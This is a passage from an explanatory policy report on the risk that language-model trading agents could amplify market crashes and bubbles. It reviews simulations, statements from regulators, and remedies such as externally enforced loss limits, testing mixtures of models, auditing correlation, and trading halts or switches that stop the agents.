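The best-known example of selling that happened faster than the market could correct it is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, briefly wiping out nearly $1 trillion, and largely recovered the same afternoon. The automated traders involved predated today's language models by more than a decade and followed much simpler rules. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, observe that flash crashes have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered, but they worry that AI could spread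 fast reactions beyond the high-frequency traders who specialise in them.

Wang and Saxena simulated that possibility by adding 400 language model agents to a market during a crash the size of the one in 2010. When the agents ran on a model that sells as prices fall, the drop deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. The result shows how bad a crash could become if the other premises hold, but it provides little evidence about whether they do, because the researchers chose the number of agents and gave them all the same tendency to sell.

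Trading halts respond to sudden moves, so a slow bubble in which the price climbs 1% a day for months would never trigger one. Only investors willing to bet against the trend could bring the price down, and they might need a lot of money and patience.

### What officials have said

Officials have better evidence about how firms use AI now than about how AI agents would behave together. In *Monsters in the deep* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called the analysis of AI trading agents "an extended thought experiment". The Bank said in an April 2025 report on AI that the technology could cause correlated behaviour, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. That October, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time,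 as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

The Bank of England's tone changed in 2026. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because more firms intend to deploy advanced AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank replied that it was already running simulations and would test for herding that could amplify selloffs.

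In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. The speech gives no evidence that they do. Wang and Saxena describe the Bank as warning that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, which is a stronger claim than Breeden made. She mentioned a meltdown only when asking whether markets might need a way to stop trading if faulty AI models caused one. The Bank's July report describes the risks from AI other than cyberattacks as "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative".

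Cecchetti and colleagues wrote a December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They list eleven features of AI that could add to financial risk, in order of importance, and put the widespread use of similar models third. The report combines published research with their own judgement about which features affect which risks, and they state that the resulting table does not show how severe those risks are. Their most concrete evidence of uniformity concerns older technology. For example, four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems.

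In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed market correlations among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In early 2025 it asked its members how they monitored AI adoption and these vulnerabilities, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that only a few collected data on AI-related market correlations. The survey is solid evidence, but mainly that regulators lack the data to check their own warning.

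In June 2026 the FSB repeated the warning in a consultation on how financial firms should adopt AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB said that shared models and data could amplify herding in a downturn. GMA Network described the draft guidelines as non-binding. The FSB has since published the final version, with 12 recommended practices.

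Seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on 23 June 2026. They asked 13 questions about brokerages that let AI agents trade and requested answers by 31 July. The letter's account of the brokerages' disclaimers rests on documents that customers can read, in which the firms say they do not supervise or audit the agents. Its warning about herding, that agents trained on similar data "may produce correlated trading decisions", is conjecture and cites no study. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August.

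### Limiting the agents' weight

Regulators could cap how much money an agent controls, how large a position it holds or how much it can lose. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had required such limits. Wang and Saxena tested hard loss limits in their simulated market. Ordinary software enforced the limits, so the language model could not override them. The limits stopped agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash. They also prevented the crashes that a single fake headline otherwise caused in every run with 400 agents. Both results held across 15 variations of the simulation.

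Such limits would be cheap for a brokerage to program, but few designs include them. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading systems, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The drawback for investors is that a cap also blocks sensible trades. If many agents reached a limit that triggers automatic sales at the same time, their selling could add to a fall, so a rule that only stops new orders would be safer for the market.

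### Adding negative feedback

Authorities could make it harder for investors to push up prices that are already rising. They might require investors who buy with borrowed money to put up more of their own, or require banks to hold more capital during booms. Regulators already have tools like these. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements for AI.

The supporting evidence comes from experiments with people. In the housing experiment, markets settled when builders weakened the feedback enough, and laboratory economies tend to be steadier when the central bank responds strongly to inflation. Nobody appears to have tested such a policy on language models in a forecasting market, and the policy might have to be much stronger to work on them. To keep forecasters with a g of 2 from destabilising the asset market, feedback strength would have to fall below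 0.5. By Bao and Hommes's formula, that would require a building response nearly twice as strong as the strongest they tried.

A policy that strong would also hold back price rises that good news justifies. The authorities would need a reasonable estimate of the asset's value, and a wrong one could push the price away from its true value.

### Testing mixtures and slowing updates

Tests of single models would have missed the trend following that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash learned from other agents, so a useful test has to mix models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has started to build one with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with simple rule-based managers. It aims to find out which conditions strengthen or weaken correlated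 decisions. The project began in June 2026 and has not yet published results.

Thorough testing could be expensive. If a mixture of models forms a bubble in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Fifteen models can fill six seats in 38,760 combinations if a model can fill more than one seat. Running each combination 59 times for 50 periods would take about 686 million forecasts, and changing a prompt or updating a model would require more. Testers would therefore have to focus on the mixtures that investors actually use, which requires better data on adoption.

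Slower updating would be simpler. If only half of the agents revised their forecasts in each period and the rest kept their previous ones, the product of the two roots in the asset market would fall from bg to bg/2, and the limit on g would double from 1.05 to 2.1. This would be just enough to stop straight-line forecasters from making the price explode, though swings would shrink by only about 2% a period. Developers could also stagger retraining by updating copies of a model on different days.

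The only evidence for slower updating is this kind of calculation, and many language models extrapolate more steeply than a straight line. Slower updating would also make prices respond more slowly to real news. If an asset's value jumped from 60 to 80 and every agent that revised its forecast got it right, the average forecast would reach only 70 in the first period. Traders who updated faster could profit from the delay, so few firms would choose to update slowly.

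### Auditing correlation and varying information

An auditor could give many models the same market scenarios and measure how often they make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues did this on a small scale with seven models. To be useful, the scenarios would have to include falling prices and bubbles, because models that disagree in calm markets may still act alike under stress. Regulators could also calculate the herding measure from real orders if brokerages labelled those from AI agents.

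Labelling would be fairly cheap, but firms would have to share information about their strategies. US regulation also has a gap. Ren and colleagues note that the model-risk guidance bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so authorities must instead limit how many institutions depend on it. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. Their conclusion partly follows from the assumption that nobody can stop or undo the most harmful actions in time. That assumption is too strict for many trades, since exchanges can halt trading, and they cancelled the most extreme trades after the Flash Crash. The paper's numbers are also illustrative, so they don't show how large the risk is.

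Using more models has some experimental support, because mixing them made errors less correlated in Begin and colleagues' prediction market. But some firms would have to use a less accurate model, and mixing would do little to reduce errors that come from shared information.

To guard against those errors, agents would need to use different sources from one another, or at least check a second source before acting on a surprising report. None of the 15 academic trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed combined such a check with a record of where the system's information came from. A second source would probably have exposed the fake headline in their test, but checking it would delay the response to true news. It would not help against a price trend, because every source reports the same price.

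### Halting trading

Trading halts have the best evidence from real markets. During the Flash Crash, an exchange automatically paused trading in share-index futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later introduced a rule that pauses trading in a single share when its price stays at the edge of a permitted range.

That rule may be too slow for AI agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, it did not trigger in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. An automatic freeze on the agents' own orders worked because it acted without waiting for a language model to respond. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked a way to switch off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures. Breeden has suggested looking into a switch that could limit or stop trading across the whole market.

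Halts prevent honest trades as well as panicked ones, and investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. A switch that turned off only AI agents could also remove buyers from the market. In a response to the FSB's consultation, the Brazilian law firm JPN Advogados cites research on algorithmic trading, an earlier form of automation. The researchers found that it made large companies' shares easier to trade, but cautioned that its operators might switch off their machines when prices fell sharply, just when other investors most needed someone to trade with.
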